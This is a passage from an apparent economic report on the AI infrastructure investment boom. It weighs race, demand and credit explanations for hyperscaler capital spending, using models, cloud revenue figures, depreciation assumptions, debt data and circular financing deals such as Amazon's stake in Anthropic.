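A rough conversion into dollars shows what these multiples mean. The five hyperscalers are forecast to spend $755bn on capex in 2026. If that were 1.5 times the efficient amount, the efficient amount would be about $500bn, still well above the $381bn they spent in 2025. If it were three times, the efficient amount would be about $250bn, slightly more than they spent in 2024. These are not the model's own estimates, because it covers investment over several years and a wider set of companies. Still, the baseline result is compatible with a very large and useful boom, and Rungcharoenkitkul himself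 describes the potential demand for AI as vast.

#### Early commitment

Firms in the model rush to invest early because a head start improves their chance of a leading position. An early investor commits its money before anyone knows how productive the technology will be, so it gives up the option of cancelling if productivity turns out to be low. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that this rush makes a bust more likely.

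Shortages can have a similar effect. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* warns that companies facing scarce electricity and chips may sign long contracts to secure supplies, which leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected. A company that expects a two-year queue for power equipment has good reason to order now, even if it would rather wait to see next year's sales.

The more the industry has already built, the more revenue it needs to cover its costs, and the better the technology has to perform to keep the boom going. In the model, a larger boom is both more likely to disappoint and more damaging if it does.

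The annual report illustrates this by comparing two outcomes as total AI capex for 2025–30 rises. It subtracts capex and debt payments from revenue and calls the result the net economic surplus. When AI "delivers", firms receive the full revenue expected. When it "disappoints", productivity is half as high and some of the financing unwinds. The surplus shrinks as competition pushes capex up, and it can become negative if AI disappoints. The surplus excludes any benefit to customers beyond what they pay, so a negative figure means losses for the industry but not necessarily for society.

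#### Debt

Debt lets a company build before it has earned the money, and it can make shareholders more willing to gamble. Suppose a $100bn data centre will earn either $160bn or $20bn, with equal chances. On average it earns $90bn, a loss of $10bn. If the owner borrows $80bn of the cost interest-free, its shareholders put in $20bn and get back either $80bn or nothing, for an average gain of $20bn. The lenders lose $30bn on average.

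Careful lenders would charge enough interest to make this project unattractive, so the gamble makes sense only if lenders misjudge the risk or lent before the company chose the project. *The AI investment race* cites James Brander and Tracy Lewis, who showed in 1986 how debt of this kind can make firms compete more aggressively.

Debt also makes a bust worse. AI chips are specialised, so the likely buyers for a struggling company's chips are other AI companies, many of which would be short of money too. A company that must repay its lenders may have to sell anyway, at a very low price. These fire sales lower the value of other companies' chips, and in the model the losses grow with debt.

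#### Contagion

The paper also maps the financial links between companies and finds that trouble at one can spread to others, especially when the network is concentrated. If an AI developer fails, a cloud company may lose both a large customer and the value of its shares in that customer. The cloud company may then cut its chip orders, which hurts the chip maker and its lenders.

Circular financing creates several of these links. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a hyperscaler buying a stake in a developer, which then spends much of the money on the hyperscaler's computing services. The hyperscaler records revenue, and the developer's greater use of compute helps to justify a higher valuation for the stake. An investor that is also the supplier has less reason than an outside investor to press the developer to economise.

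#### The assumptions behind the results

The argument that rivals build too much depends heavily on the assumption that a few firms take most of the revenue. If revenue were spread across many firms, and each earned a normal return on its capacity, a firm would gain little by spending to displace a rival. Calibration with company accounts can help estimate how much a contest would inflate investment, but it doesn't test whether the industry is a contest.

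Demand matters for the reason given in the square-root example. If cheaper AI brings in many new customers, the prize grows as companies build, and much of their spending creates value. If demand is inelastic, extra capacity mostly lowers prices, and a company can expand only by taking sales from others. The short-run elasticity estimates in the previous section are mostly near or below 1, the point at which a price cut stops raising revenue. If demand were that unresponsive over the life of a data centre, the higher multiple would be more plausible. But companies are building for the customers they will have in several years, who will have had time to reorganise their work around cheaper AI.

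The results on busts depend more on how fixed companies' commitments are. A company with cash, short leases and other uses for its chips can survive a bad year that would force an indebted rival to sell. Many companies could therefore over-invest without causing a crash, while even a boom of the right size could end in one if companies financed it badly. BIS chose the halving of productivity as a scenario and gives no probability for it.

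### Why "prisoner's dilemma" fits only some payoffs

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both do better if they both hold back than if they both compete. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026), a discussion paper from the Takshashila Institution in Bangalore, scores the outcomes for two companies. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both invest heavily. If only one invests, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company therefore scores higher by investing, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or invests (2 rather than 1), so both invest and get 2 each instead of 3.

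These scores are judgements about how bad it is to fall behind. Goswami thinks falling behind threatens a company's existence, while overspending only costs it money. He also cautions that the game is an approximation, because a competitor's lead would leave a company with fewer engineers to hire and scarcer supplies, and because there is less reason to invest if larger models bring smaller improvements.

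The next table shows how small changes to the contest can turn it into a different game. Two firms each spend either $100bn or $200bn, and the figures are expected profits in billions of dollars.

| Assumption | Both spend 100 | Only one spends 200 (it / its rival) | Both spend 200 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize is fixed at 900 | 350 each | 400 / 200 | 250 each | Both spend 200 and regret it |
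| The prize is 500 plus twice total spending | 350 each | 533 / 267 | 450 each | Both spend 200 and are glad |
| The prize is 900, but falls to 500 if both spend 200 | 350 each | 400 / 200 | 50 each | One spends 200, the other 100 |
| The prize is 900, but spending twice as much gives only a 55% chance | 350 each | 295 / 305 | 250 each | Both spend 100 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma only when the prize is fixed. If the prize grows quickly enough, each firm still wants to spend more whatever its rival does, but both are better off when both spend more. Budgets would rise in either case, and executives in either case could say they can't risk falling behind.

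If two large expansions would cause a glut, the firms are playing a game of chicken. Each wants to expand only if the other holds back, so a firm may announce its plans early and publicly to scare off its rival. If both announce and neither gives way, they get the worst outcome in the table. If spending hardly affects who wins, perhaps because customers are loyal or talent matters more than chips, neither firm has a reason to raise its budget.

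Disaster risk can also change how rivals respond to each other. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that researchers there found that if one company credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too, which would not happen in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Do winners take most?

An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the race to build the best AI "a winner-take-all game with strong network effects". A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. The case for strong network effects is weaker for AI models, because a programmer using a coding model gains little directly from other people's use of it, although their use may give the developer data or revenue to improve it.

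The leading models on OpenRouter change quickly, which is evidence against any company gaining a lasting lead. A company that spent heavily to have the best model in the spring of 2025 could have lost that position by winter.

But models are replaced faster than companies are. A developer can keep its lead by replacing its own model, as Apple does with phones. OpenRouter also makes switching unusually easy, and Demirer and colleagues' data on Azure customers suggest that its users may be less loyal than most. High turnover among models is therefore good evidence that no single model will dominate for long, but weaker evidence that a few companies won't.

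Open models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, are a more serious problem for the winner-take-most view. Goswami reports that models from DeepSeek, Kimi and others have stayed within roughly six months of the best closed ones and cost much less to run. A closed developer can charge extra for a better model, but customers satisfied with last year's quality can use an open one cheaply. Even a short lead can still be worth a lot to a bank or a software company that wants the best tool available. The lead would also matter more if the best model could help its owner build the next one faster.

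Economies of scale push the industry towards concentration, because a developer pays to train a model once and can then sell it to any number of people. If training costs $5bn, a developer with 10 million customers must recover $500 from each, while one with 100 million needs only $50. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) likewise argues that high development costs favour the concentration of AI capabilities. The hyperscalers' growing share of the world's compute also suggests concentration, but it reflects who has been buying chips and is only weak evidence of who will make money from them.

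Even if training requires scale, the owner of a data centre doesn't have to back the winning model, because it can rent its chips to whoever wins. This makes losing less costly, which encourages firms to spend more. In the two-firm contest for $900bn, suppose the loser could recover half of what it spent. The firms would then spend $514bn instead of $450bn, but they would waste less, because their combined cost after resale would fall to $386bn.

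Contest theorists can answer much of this evidence by pointing out that a contest doesn't need a single winner. Derek Clark and Christian Riis analysed contests with several prizes in 1996, and *The AI investment race* cites them too. In their model, firms that miss the first prize can still win the next. With five firms competing for $900bn, total spending is $720bn if one firm wins it all, $608bn if two winners share the money equally, and $470bn if three do. Spending falls to zero only when all five are sure of an equal share. An industry with three comfortable leaders could therefore still waste a great deal of money on the competition to become one of them.

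A contest doesn't need a permanent winner either. If the $900bn came as nine yearly prizes of $100bn, three firms would together spend about $67bn a year, or the same $600bn as before over nine years. One would expect the lead to change often in a contest among evenly matched rivals.

Open models are harder to answer this way because they reduce the profit that firms are competing for. If cheap imitation cut the leaders' total profit from $900bn to $300bn, and the three firms knew it, they would spend only $200bn between them. How much a leader can earn before followers catch up therefore matters more than how soon they do.

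Companies set their budgets by the prize they expect, which may be larger than the one they get. BIS suggests that the perception that only a few firms will dominate may partly drive investment. Three firms that expected a prize of $900bn would spend $600bn between them, and if the prize turned out to be $300bn, they would lose $300bn in total. If firms are overestimating the prize in this way, evidence that AI markets will stay open and competitive would weaken the claim that winners take most, but it would also suggest that firms are overbuilding by more.

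## The view that building follows demand and expected profit

On the demand view, most of the boom can be explained without a race. AI became much more useful, customers offered to pay for it, and owners expanded to serve them. Rivalry determines which company serves each customer, but a single owner of the whole industry would have built on a similar scale.

### What the spending implies about productivity

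Wachter and Wachter assume that companies maximise their value, and ask how productive AI would have to be for the spending to make sense. They treat the five hyperscalers as an AI sector whose output, Y, depends on its capital, K, and its productivity, z:

Y = z^(1−α) · K^α

They set α at 1/3, so doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%. Each extra dollar of capital therefore adds less than the one before, and companies stop buying when the last dollar is expected to earn just enough to cover its yearly cost:

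E[α · (z/K)^(1−α)] = r + δ

The left side is the output expected from one more dollar of capital. On the right, r is the return owners require, and δ is the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. With r at 15% and δ at 25%, a dollar of capital must bring in 40 cents a year, of which 25 cents pays for replacement and 15 cents goes to the owners.

Leaving aside the chance of further jumps in productivity, the best amount of capital is

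K = z · [α/(r + δ)]^(1/(1−α))

The expression in square brackets stays the same when productivity changes, so companies that become twice as productive want twice the capital. The size of a surge in investment therefore shows how large a jump in productivity the companies believe has happened.

To estimate the jump in productivity, the Wachters assume that a quarter of the capital wore out in 2022 and that the $155bn spent that year only replaced it, which implies a stock of $620bn. They put spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452bn. If productivity rose 2.7-fold, companies would first replace the worn-out $155bn and add about $1,050bn, bringing the stock to about $1,670bn. Replacing a quarter of that larger stock in each of the next three years would cost another $1,250bn. The total is about $2,450bn, so a 2.7-fold jump fits the spending.

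In this model, cheaper finance could not easily explain the surge. Even if the return that owners required had fallen from 15% to zero, the capital they wanted would only have doubled.

But the companies had spent only a quarter of the $2,452bn by the end of 2025. The rest consists of forecasts for 2026 and the Wachters' own estimate of $1,090bn for 2027, for which no company had yet given formal guidance. Mint (2026) has since reported that analysts expect the major data-centre operators to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

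The method also measures managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. The Wachters acknowledge that shared optimism, or a race in which every company expects to win the same customers, could produce the same spending with a smaller gain in productivity. Conversely, cautious managers, or companies that limit capacity to keep prices high, would invest less than the true gain justified.

Hope of later breakthroughs also complicates the estimate. In the model, a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump next year makes companies want 78% more capital before that jump happens. The Wachters assume that such hopes begin only in 2028. If managers already had them in 2025, companies are building some of today's capacity for AI that does not yet exist, and the jump that has already happened is smaller than 2.7-fold.

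### From productivity to economic growth

In the Wachters' model, the AI sector produced about 3% of the economy's output before the boom. Growing to 2.7 times that size adds about 5% to GDP. This is the low end of their range of 5 to 58 percentage points of growth by 2030, in addition to the growth they expect from the rest of the economy.

The higher figures depend on further jumps of the same size. The Wachters put the chance of such a jump at 50% in each of 2029 and 2030, which leads to three scenarios.

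| Further jumps | Chance | AI productivity, compared with before the boom | AI share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.7 times | 8% | 5% | $441bn |
| One | 50% | 7.2 times | 19% | 20% | $1,186bn |
| Two | 25% | 19.5 times | 39% | 58% | $3,192bn |

The Wachters chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they note that forecasts of advanced AI differ widely. Company spending supports only the first row. The 58% comes from assuming that the same thing happens twice more.

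Even in the first row's scenario, capital spending may not keep rising. If companies are right about the first jump and no other follows, investment settles at $441bn a year, far below the $755bn forecast for 2026, because replacing a stock of equipment costs less than building it up.

### What customers are paying

Cloud revenue gives more direct evidence of demand. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports the companies' revenue and Synergy Research's estimate of the whole market. *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison* (Qian, 2026) adds Google Cloud's order backlog, the value of signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) describes what Microsoft's filing discloses about OpenAI, its largest AI customer.

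| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Change in a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) revenue | $46.0bn | +39% | Company accounts, unaudited |
| Microsoft Azure revenue | $33.2bn | +48% | Company accounts, unaudited |
| Google Cloud revenue | $30.7bn | +103% | Company accounts, unaudited |
| Cloud infrastructure market | $167.7bn | +55% | Synergy Research estimate |
| Microsoft order backlog | $677bn | +73% | Company figure, unaudited |
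| Google Cloud order backlog | $561bn | – | Company figure, unaudited |
| Microsoft revenue from OpenAI | $10.0bn | – | Regulatory filing, unaudited |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue owed to Microsoft | 20% | – | Press report, unconfirmed by either company |

Auditors check annual accounts in full but only review quarterly ones, so the capex figures up to 2025 are more reliable than any of the latest evidence on demand. Google's revenue also includes sales of its TPU chips to other data centres, a different business from renting out computing power.

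AI services make up about a third of the cloud market, according to Synergy Research. That is roughly $56bn a quarter, while the five hyperscalers' capital spending was about $230bn in the same three months. The gap is less alarming than it looks because the equipment will earn money for years and the companies also use it for their own products, such as search and advertising.

A fairer test compares the growth in profit with the return owners need. Operating profit is measured after depreciation, so on the Wachters' assumptions each dollar of capital must add 15 cents to annual operating profit. Amazon and Alphabet spent $223bn in 2025, which would have to add about $33bn a year. Qian's figures show quarterly operating profit rising by about 56% at AWS, to $17.8bn, and tripling at Google Cloud, to $11.1bn. The combined increase from a year earlier is nearly $14bn, or $56bn at an annual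 rate.

This test favours the companies, because some of the extra profit would have come without new equipment and their accounts spread the cost of servers over more years than the Wachters do. It will also get harder to pass. Alphabet still plans to spend $195–205bn in 2026, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), and Amazon about $220bn. To pass, the two companies would need to earn another $63bn a year from that spending. Amazon's Andy Jassy projects that AWS revenue will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would almost double it.

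#### Are companies really short of capacity?

Executives have been reporting shortages for at least a year. In October 2025, Microsoft expected its cloud capacity to remain tight until at least June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*). IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) quotes Jassy telling investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers use new capacity almost as fast as it arrives. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said outside software was sending almost 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's models, over four times as many as a year earlier.

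Sellers' actions are better evidence of demand than their claims of a shortage, because they have an obvious reason to describe demand as overwhelming and a shortage at today's price might vanish at a higher one. Qian reports that Alphabet has been buying computing from other companies to serve its customers, which would make little sense if its own chips were idle.

Companies with idle chips would also tend to cut prices to attract customers, which would lower their margins. Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2% in a year, and AWS's rose from about 35% to 39%. Microsoft is an exception. Its cloud gross margin was 68% in the June quarter of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, and 65% a year later. The company attributed the fall to AI investment and a shift in sales towards Azure, so it doesn't necessarily mean that demand is weak.

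### How much of the demand comes from AI developers?

OpenAI accounts for a large part of Microsoft's backlog of future business. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported a backlog of $678bn at the end of June, up 84% from $368bn a year earlier. Excluding OpenAI, the backlog grew 25%. Other customers made up at most $368bn of the earlier figure, so they made up at most $460bn of the later one. OpenAI therefore owed at least $218bn, about a third of the total. If it cannot pay, Microsoft will have to find other users for the capacity.

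Microsoft says that customers other than frontier developers provided nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June, and all the growth in its backlog in the last quarter of that year. But "Microsoft Cloud" includes office software, which needs much less AI computing than training or running a large model. If all of OpenAI's $10bn counted as Azure sales, it would be 30% of Azure's revenue in the latest quarter.

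The backlog then stopped growing. Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) reports that new commercial bookings in the September quarter were 12% lower than a year earlier. A flat backlog means that Microsoft signed about as much business as it delivered, and one quarter is too short to establish a trend. Still, Microsoft will eventually need more new contracts for revenue to keep growing.

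Rent from OpenAI or Anthropic is good evidence of demand only if their own customers ultimately pay it. Jessica Wachter told Mint that the two developers' growing revenue shows that people will pay for their services. OpenAI claimed a 32% rise in enterprise revenue for July, but this only partly supports her view because some of the increase appears to have been taken from competitors.

Microsoft's accounts are better evidence of what OpenAI spends than of what it earns. OpenAI's payments are growing quickly, with $10bn in the latest quarter compared with $24.1bn in the whole of the previous financial year. But they combine cloud services with a share of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft does not publish the split. OpenAI can pay for the cloud services with money from investors as well as customers, and some of those investors are also suppliers.

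### Will the contracts last as long as the assets?

Microsoft's backlog of customer contracts has an average duration of 2.3 years, but a data centre lasts for decades, and a company may take on loans or leases that run as long. By March 2026, Microsoft had signed $196.6bn of leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun. Alphabet had signed $75.6bn of such leases, with terms of up to 25 years.

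The average includes some long contracts. About 30% of Microsoft's backlog is due to become revenue within a year. If 2.3 years is the average wait for revenue, the average for the other 70% is about three years. Short-lived assets, which Microsoft will replace fairly soon, made up about two thirds of its capital spending in the June quarter and, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026), about three quarters in the September quarter. If orders fall, the company can stop buying chips long before its leases end.

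That flexibility applies only to future purchases. A server that must earn money for six years will often need a second customer after its first contract ends, and the building will need several. Alphabet faces a similar gap in timing. More than 55% of Google Cloud's backlog is due within two years. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run past 2031. Alphabet can also use income from search and advertising to help pay for these commitments.

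### How long does a chip stay useful?

Before 2022, large technology companies usually assumed that a server would last three or four years. Most now assume a longer life, which spreads the cost over more years and raises profit in the early ones. A $60bn purchase reduces yearly profit by $20bn if the company assumes a three-year life, but by only $10bn if it assumes six years, though the cash paid is the same.

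The Wachters use company filings to trace changes in the number of years over which companies depreciate their equipment. Microsoft moved from four years to six, and estimated that this would add $3.7bn to its operating income in the 2023 financial year. Alphabet made the same change and cut its 2023 depreciation by $3.9bn. Meta moved to 5.5 years. Amazon reached six in 2024, then returned to five for some of its equipment in 2025, citing the faster pace of AI development. Together, the four companies' extensions reduced yearly depreciation by more than $10bn.

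Sceptics suspect that the longer lives make AI look more profitable than it is, and Amazon's reversal supports them. Microsoft defended the longer lives by saying that better software had made its servers more efficient to run. Even if a newer chip is far better, an older one is also worth keeping as long as customers will pay more than it costs to power and maintain, which could be a long time during a shortage. But if supply catches up, older chips will probably lose their customers first. A chip's lifetime therefore depends partly on the same demand that it is supposed to be evidence for.

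The table repeats the Wachters' calculation for other lifetimes, with all capital wearing out at the same rate.

| Useful life | Yearly earnings needed per dollar of capital | Productivity jump implied by the spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 65 cents | 3.4-fold |
| 3 years | 48 cents | 3.0-fold |
| 4 years (the Wachters' assumption) | 40 cents | 2.7-fold |
| 6 years | 32 cents | 2.3-fold |

In a separate test, the Wachters assume that buildings last 20 years and computing equipment five, which lowers the jump to 2.2-fold. Short lifetimes are consistent with the demand account, but they mean companies must expect more from AI to justify their spending.

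### Why don't productivity studies show the same gains?

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. The Wachters' lowest figure is more than seven times as large and covers a shorter period.

Part of the gap arises because the estimates measure different things. The Wachters count all extra GDP, including the output that comes just from having more data centres. In their model, the productivity jump raises the AI sector's output by 93% before companies add any capital. The sector makes up 3% of the economy, so this increase equals about 3% of GDP, still four times Acemoglu's figure.

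Acemoglu and the Wachters also reach different results partly because they use different methods. Acemoglu worked from the tasks that AI might perform and the savings on each, which can miss uses nobody has thought of yet. The Wachters rely on the judgement of companies that are risking their own money, but this method cannot detect a mistake that all those companies share. The Wachters accept that the productivity boom has so far appeared in investment data but not in productivity data.

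New technologies are often slow to affect productivity. Electrification took about 40 years to spread from power companies to the rest of the economy, and American railways kept adding track until 1916, decades after their first great construction boom. John Turner, a financial historian quoted by Mint, calls investment a "useful bubble" when it loses money for its backers but leaves society with valuable infrastructure. Railway track was still useful decades later, whereas most of the chips bought in 2026 will probably need replacing by the early 2030s. If businesses adopt AI as slowly as they adopted electricity, the economy may eventually see the gains the Wachters describe, but too late for the companies that bought those chips.

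## The view that credit and optimism sustain the boom

If businesses take years to profit from AI, someone has to pay for the chips in the meantime. On the credit view, the boom continues because shareholders and lenders are willing to pay, and it will end when they no longer are. This explanation doesn't require companies to be racing each other, since a single owner of the whole industry would also build more when investors valued its data centres highly and it could borrow cheaply.

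Supporters of this view disagree about whether the money is wasted. One economist has shown how excessive optimism could leave the economy permanently richer, while another expects almost nothing to come of it.

### How temporary optimism can have permanent effects

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which all investors hold the same beliefs, so rivalry plays no part. When investors value existing capital well above the cost of replacing it, companies build more. The capital stock settles where each dollar of capital pays just enough to cover wear and the return its owners require:

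payout = δ + ρ/(1 + θW)

Here δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and W is the owners' wealth. ρ is the return they would require if they had almost no wealth, and θ measures how much that return falls as they grow richer and save more.

Normally the payout falls as capital becomes plentiful, and only one capital stock satisfies the equation. AI can change this because it does work that people used to do. For a while, adding AI is like hiring more workers to use the other machines, which stops the payout from falling. It also shifts income from workers to owners, who save more of it and accept lower returns. The table uses invented figures, with δ and ρ at 10% and θ at 0.25.

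| Capital stock | Payout per dollar | Payout owners need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 cents | 18.0 cents | Stays at 1 |
| 2.5 | 15.0 cents | 16.2 cents | Shrinks towards 1 |
| 4 | 15.0 cents | 15.0 cents | Threshold |
| 7 | 15.0 cents | 13.6 cents | Grows towards 12 |
| 12 | 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents | Stays at 12 |

Investors can be rational in an economy with 1 unit of capital or in one with 12, but an economy that starts at 1 cannot reach 12 just because everyone rationally expects it to. Payouts and price gains would have to justify the high valuation at every point along the way, and they are too small when capital is below 4 units. Rational investors therefore pay prices that keep the economy at 1.

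The capital stock can grow further if investors wrongly believe that capital earns an extra return. With the figures in the table, they must believe in an extra 3.4 percentage points a year for the stock to start moving from 1 to 12. Once the stock reaches 2.5, an extra 1.9 points is enough, and at 4 the growth continues without the false belief.

Meanwhile, the extra return fails to appear and investors gradually lose faith in it. After t years they still believe in

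x = x₀/(1 + ht)

where x₀ is the extra return they first imagined and h is the weight they initially give to new evidence. Suppose the capital stock takes six years to grow steadily from 1 to 4. Investors who start at 5 points with h at 0.1 still believe in 3.8 points after three years, which is more than enough. Investors who start at 8 points with h at 2 are down to 2.7 after one year, when they need 3.1, so the boom fails. Stubborn optimism can therefore achieve more than greater optimism that fades quickly.

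Prices eventually fall in either case. If they fall before the capital stock reaches 4, Caballero finds that the economy returns to where it began. If they fall later, investors still lose money, but owners have good reason to keep the capital and add to it. Workers then earn higher wages but a smaller share of total income.

The model shows that this is possible but doesn't estimate where the real threshold lies. It also leaves out debt, so a fall in prices cannot bankrupt anyone in it. The omission matters because AI capital must be continually replaced. If a quarter wears out each year, as the Wachters assume, a three-year halt in building would leave 42% of the stock. An economy that had crossed the threshold could fall back below it if lenders stopped financing replacements.

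### Storm's case that scaling will not pay

Storm (2025) argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that more chips will not make general-purpose language models good enough to repay the investment. He is more hopeful about specialised tools, such as those that predict protein shapes. He names four bottlenecks, and the evidence from 2026 supports some much better than others.

**Revenue.** Storm expects customers to pay too little to cover more than $5 trillion of spending on data centres over five years. He predicts that Chinese competition will push prices down while the cost of running models rises faster than revenue. OpenAI did cut prices in 2026, partly under pressure from Chinese rivals, but profits at Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses rose sharply. Demand has shown signs of weakening since then. Hindustan Times' *The AI industry’s gigantic debts are making investors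 nervous* reports that AI spending by customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, has been flat since July.

He was right that companies would borrow heavily. He also warned that chips could become obsolete within two or three years, leaving lenders with nearly worthless collateral. That has yet to happen on a large scale, and his warning won't be properly tested until the chip shortage ends. Hock Tan, the head of the chip designer Broadcom, thinks the shortage may last until 2028 or 2029, according to Xataka's *El nuevo cuello de botella de la IA*.

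Storm thought the time needed to build a large data centre could grow from about two years to seven or more, as builders ran short of workers, electrical equipment and grid connections. In the newsletter post *AI*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, Parekh (2026) reports that at least 47 large American projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. The post also cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of the planned American pipeline is credible. Some companies still build quickly, but of Storm's predictions, this one has held up best. It also weakens his first argument, because a glut of AI services is less likely if companies cannot finish their data centres.

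**Technology.** Storm argues that scaling is already bringing diminishing returns. He cites a 2025 study by Apple researchers in which leading models failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle even when given the method for solving it. This prediction has held up worst, since leading models kept improving at reasoning and programming through 2026. The scaling laws of 2020 also already included diminishing returns.

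He has a better case against simply making each training run larger. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's initial training than for GPT-4.5's, and got a better model through further training. But further training and longer reasoning also need chips.

### From cash to debt

Large technology companies used to pay for most of their investment from profits. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a BIS bulletin published in January, found that the five hyperscalers had long carried less debt than other American firms. By 2025, they were spending more than half of the cash from their operations on new equipment and buildings.

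Smaller companies have turned to private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to businesses. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that such loans to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing to more than $200bn, nearly 8% of all private credit. They expect these loans to reach $300–600bn by 2030. The average loan was $169m, so most borrowers were far smaller than Amazon or Microsoft.

These borrowers paid about 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, almost the same as companies in other industries. Aldasoro and colleagues contrast this with high share prices, and suggest that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much. But lenders and shareholders could both be right if a company has an ordinary chance of going bankrupt and a small chance of becoming enormous. Shareholders would pay for that small chance, while lenders would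 receive the same interest however large the company became.

Hyperscalers still rely mainly on bonds. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (March 2026) reports that they issued more than $100bn of bonds in 2025, mostly with terms longer than five years. It also describes "shadow borrowing", in which a separate company takes on the debt for a data centre that a hyperscaler promises to rent.

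Meta's project in El Paso, Texas, follows this pattern. Hindustan Times reports that a holding company called Wurldwide owns the site. Meta owns 20% of Wurldwide, and the asset manager BlackRock owns the rest. Wurldwide borrowed $13bn in August 2026, and Meta agreed to rent the site for 20 years. Meta's rent will pay the lenders, but the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. Credit-rating agencies place the project only one notch below Meta, because repayment depends largely on Meta.

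The table sets out the same article's figures for borrowing in 2026, up to October.

| Borrower | New debt, $ billions |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | 214 |
| SoftBank and SpaceX | 91 |
| Chipmakers and their suppliers | 84 |
| Separate data-centre companies, such as Wurldwide | 79 |
| Ten neoclouds listed on stock exchanges | 57 |
| Oracle | 25 |
| Electricity utilities and makers of other data-centre equipment | About 300 |
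| Total | Nearly 850 |

The four largest hyperscalers borrowed only $83bn in all of 2025. But the 2026 total overstates what AI has added, since it includes utilities, which always borrow to build power stations. The companies in that total issued roughly a quarter as much debt in 2023, so perhaps $200bn of the 2026 figure is ordinary borrowing. Xataka reports a narrower Morgan Stanley estimate of $466bn for AI companies up to September, more than four times the figure a year earlier.

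Leases add further obligations. According to Hindustan Times, the five hyperscalers have signed $1.2 trillion of leases that have not yet begun.

### Following the money round a circular deal

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* traces the payments between Amazon and Anthropic. Amazon invested $8bn in two equal instalments, announced in September 2023 and November 2024.

| Event | Who pays whom | What Amazon records |
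|---|---|---|
| Amazon invests in Anthropic | Amazon pays Anthropic | An asset |
| Anthropic buys cloud services and Trainium chips | Anthropic pays Amazon | Revenue |
| Amazon adds data centres to serve Anthropic | Amazon pays builders and suppliers | Capital spending, which becomes a cost over several years |
| Other investors value Anthropic more highly | They pay Anthropic for new shares | A gain on Amazon's stake, but no cash |

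By February 2026, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $60.6bn. The paper objects that Amazon calculated this value with its own financial models, based partly on information outsiders cannot see. This is common for shares that do not trade on a market, and new investors had just valued Anthropic at $380bn, though Amazon's continued support may have influenced those investors.

Such a deal can make a supplier's finances look stronger than they are. Suppose, in a simplified case, that a cloud company invests $10bn in a developer, which spends it all on cloud services that cost $6bn to provide. The cloud company reports $10bn of revenue and $4bn of profit, but it has $6bn less cash and a stake in the developer. If the developer fails and the stake becomes worthless, the cloud company will have lost $6bn on a deal that first appeared profitable. The stake may be worth far more than $10bn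 if the developer succeeds.

If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose its stake and have to find another user for the New Carlisle data centre. It could probably survive this because it has other profitable businesses. A neocloud that lost its main customer might default, leaving its lenders with the loss.

Suppliers sometimes take on that risk too. Hindustan Times reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $300bn of debt that customers use to buy its chips. Nvidia receives the money from a sale now but may have to repay the lenders later.

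#### The defence: ordinary supplier finance

Suppliers have long helped customers pay for their products, as car makers do when they lend to drivers. A supplier can often judge a customer's prospects better than a bank can, and it may be able to find another user for the equipment if the customer fails. The money is also not entirely circular. Anthropic raised $46.5bn in three funding rounds between March 2025 and February 2026, far more than the $8bn from Amazon, and it has paying customers.

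The comparison with cars is weaker when a few customers account for much of the business. Car makers lend to millions of people, most of whom work outside the car industry. If demand for AI fell, several developers could struggle at once and leave their suppliers with the same unwanted chips. After the telecoms boom, equipment makers such as Lucent similarly lost money on loans that phone companies could no longer repay.

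### Credit tightens in autumn 2026

The strain became most visible at CoreWeave, a neocloud that rents data-centre space for 15 years or more, fills it with chips and sublets it for shorter periods to companies such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If these tenants leave while CoreWeave's own lease has years to run, it must find new ones or keep paying rent on empty space. *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*, a New York Times report carried by The Business Times, puts CoreWeave's liabilities at $72bn. The company says its complex financing reflects discipline.

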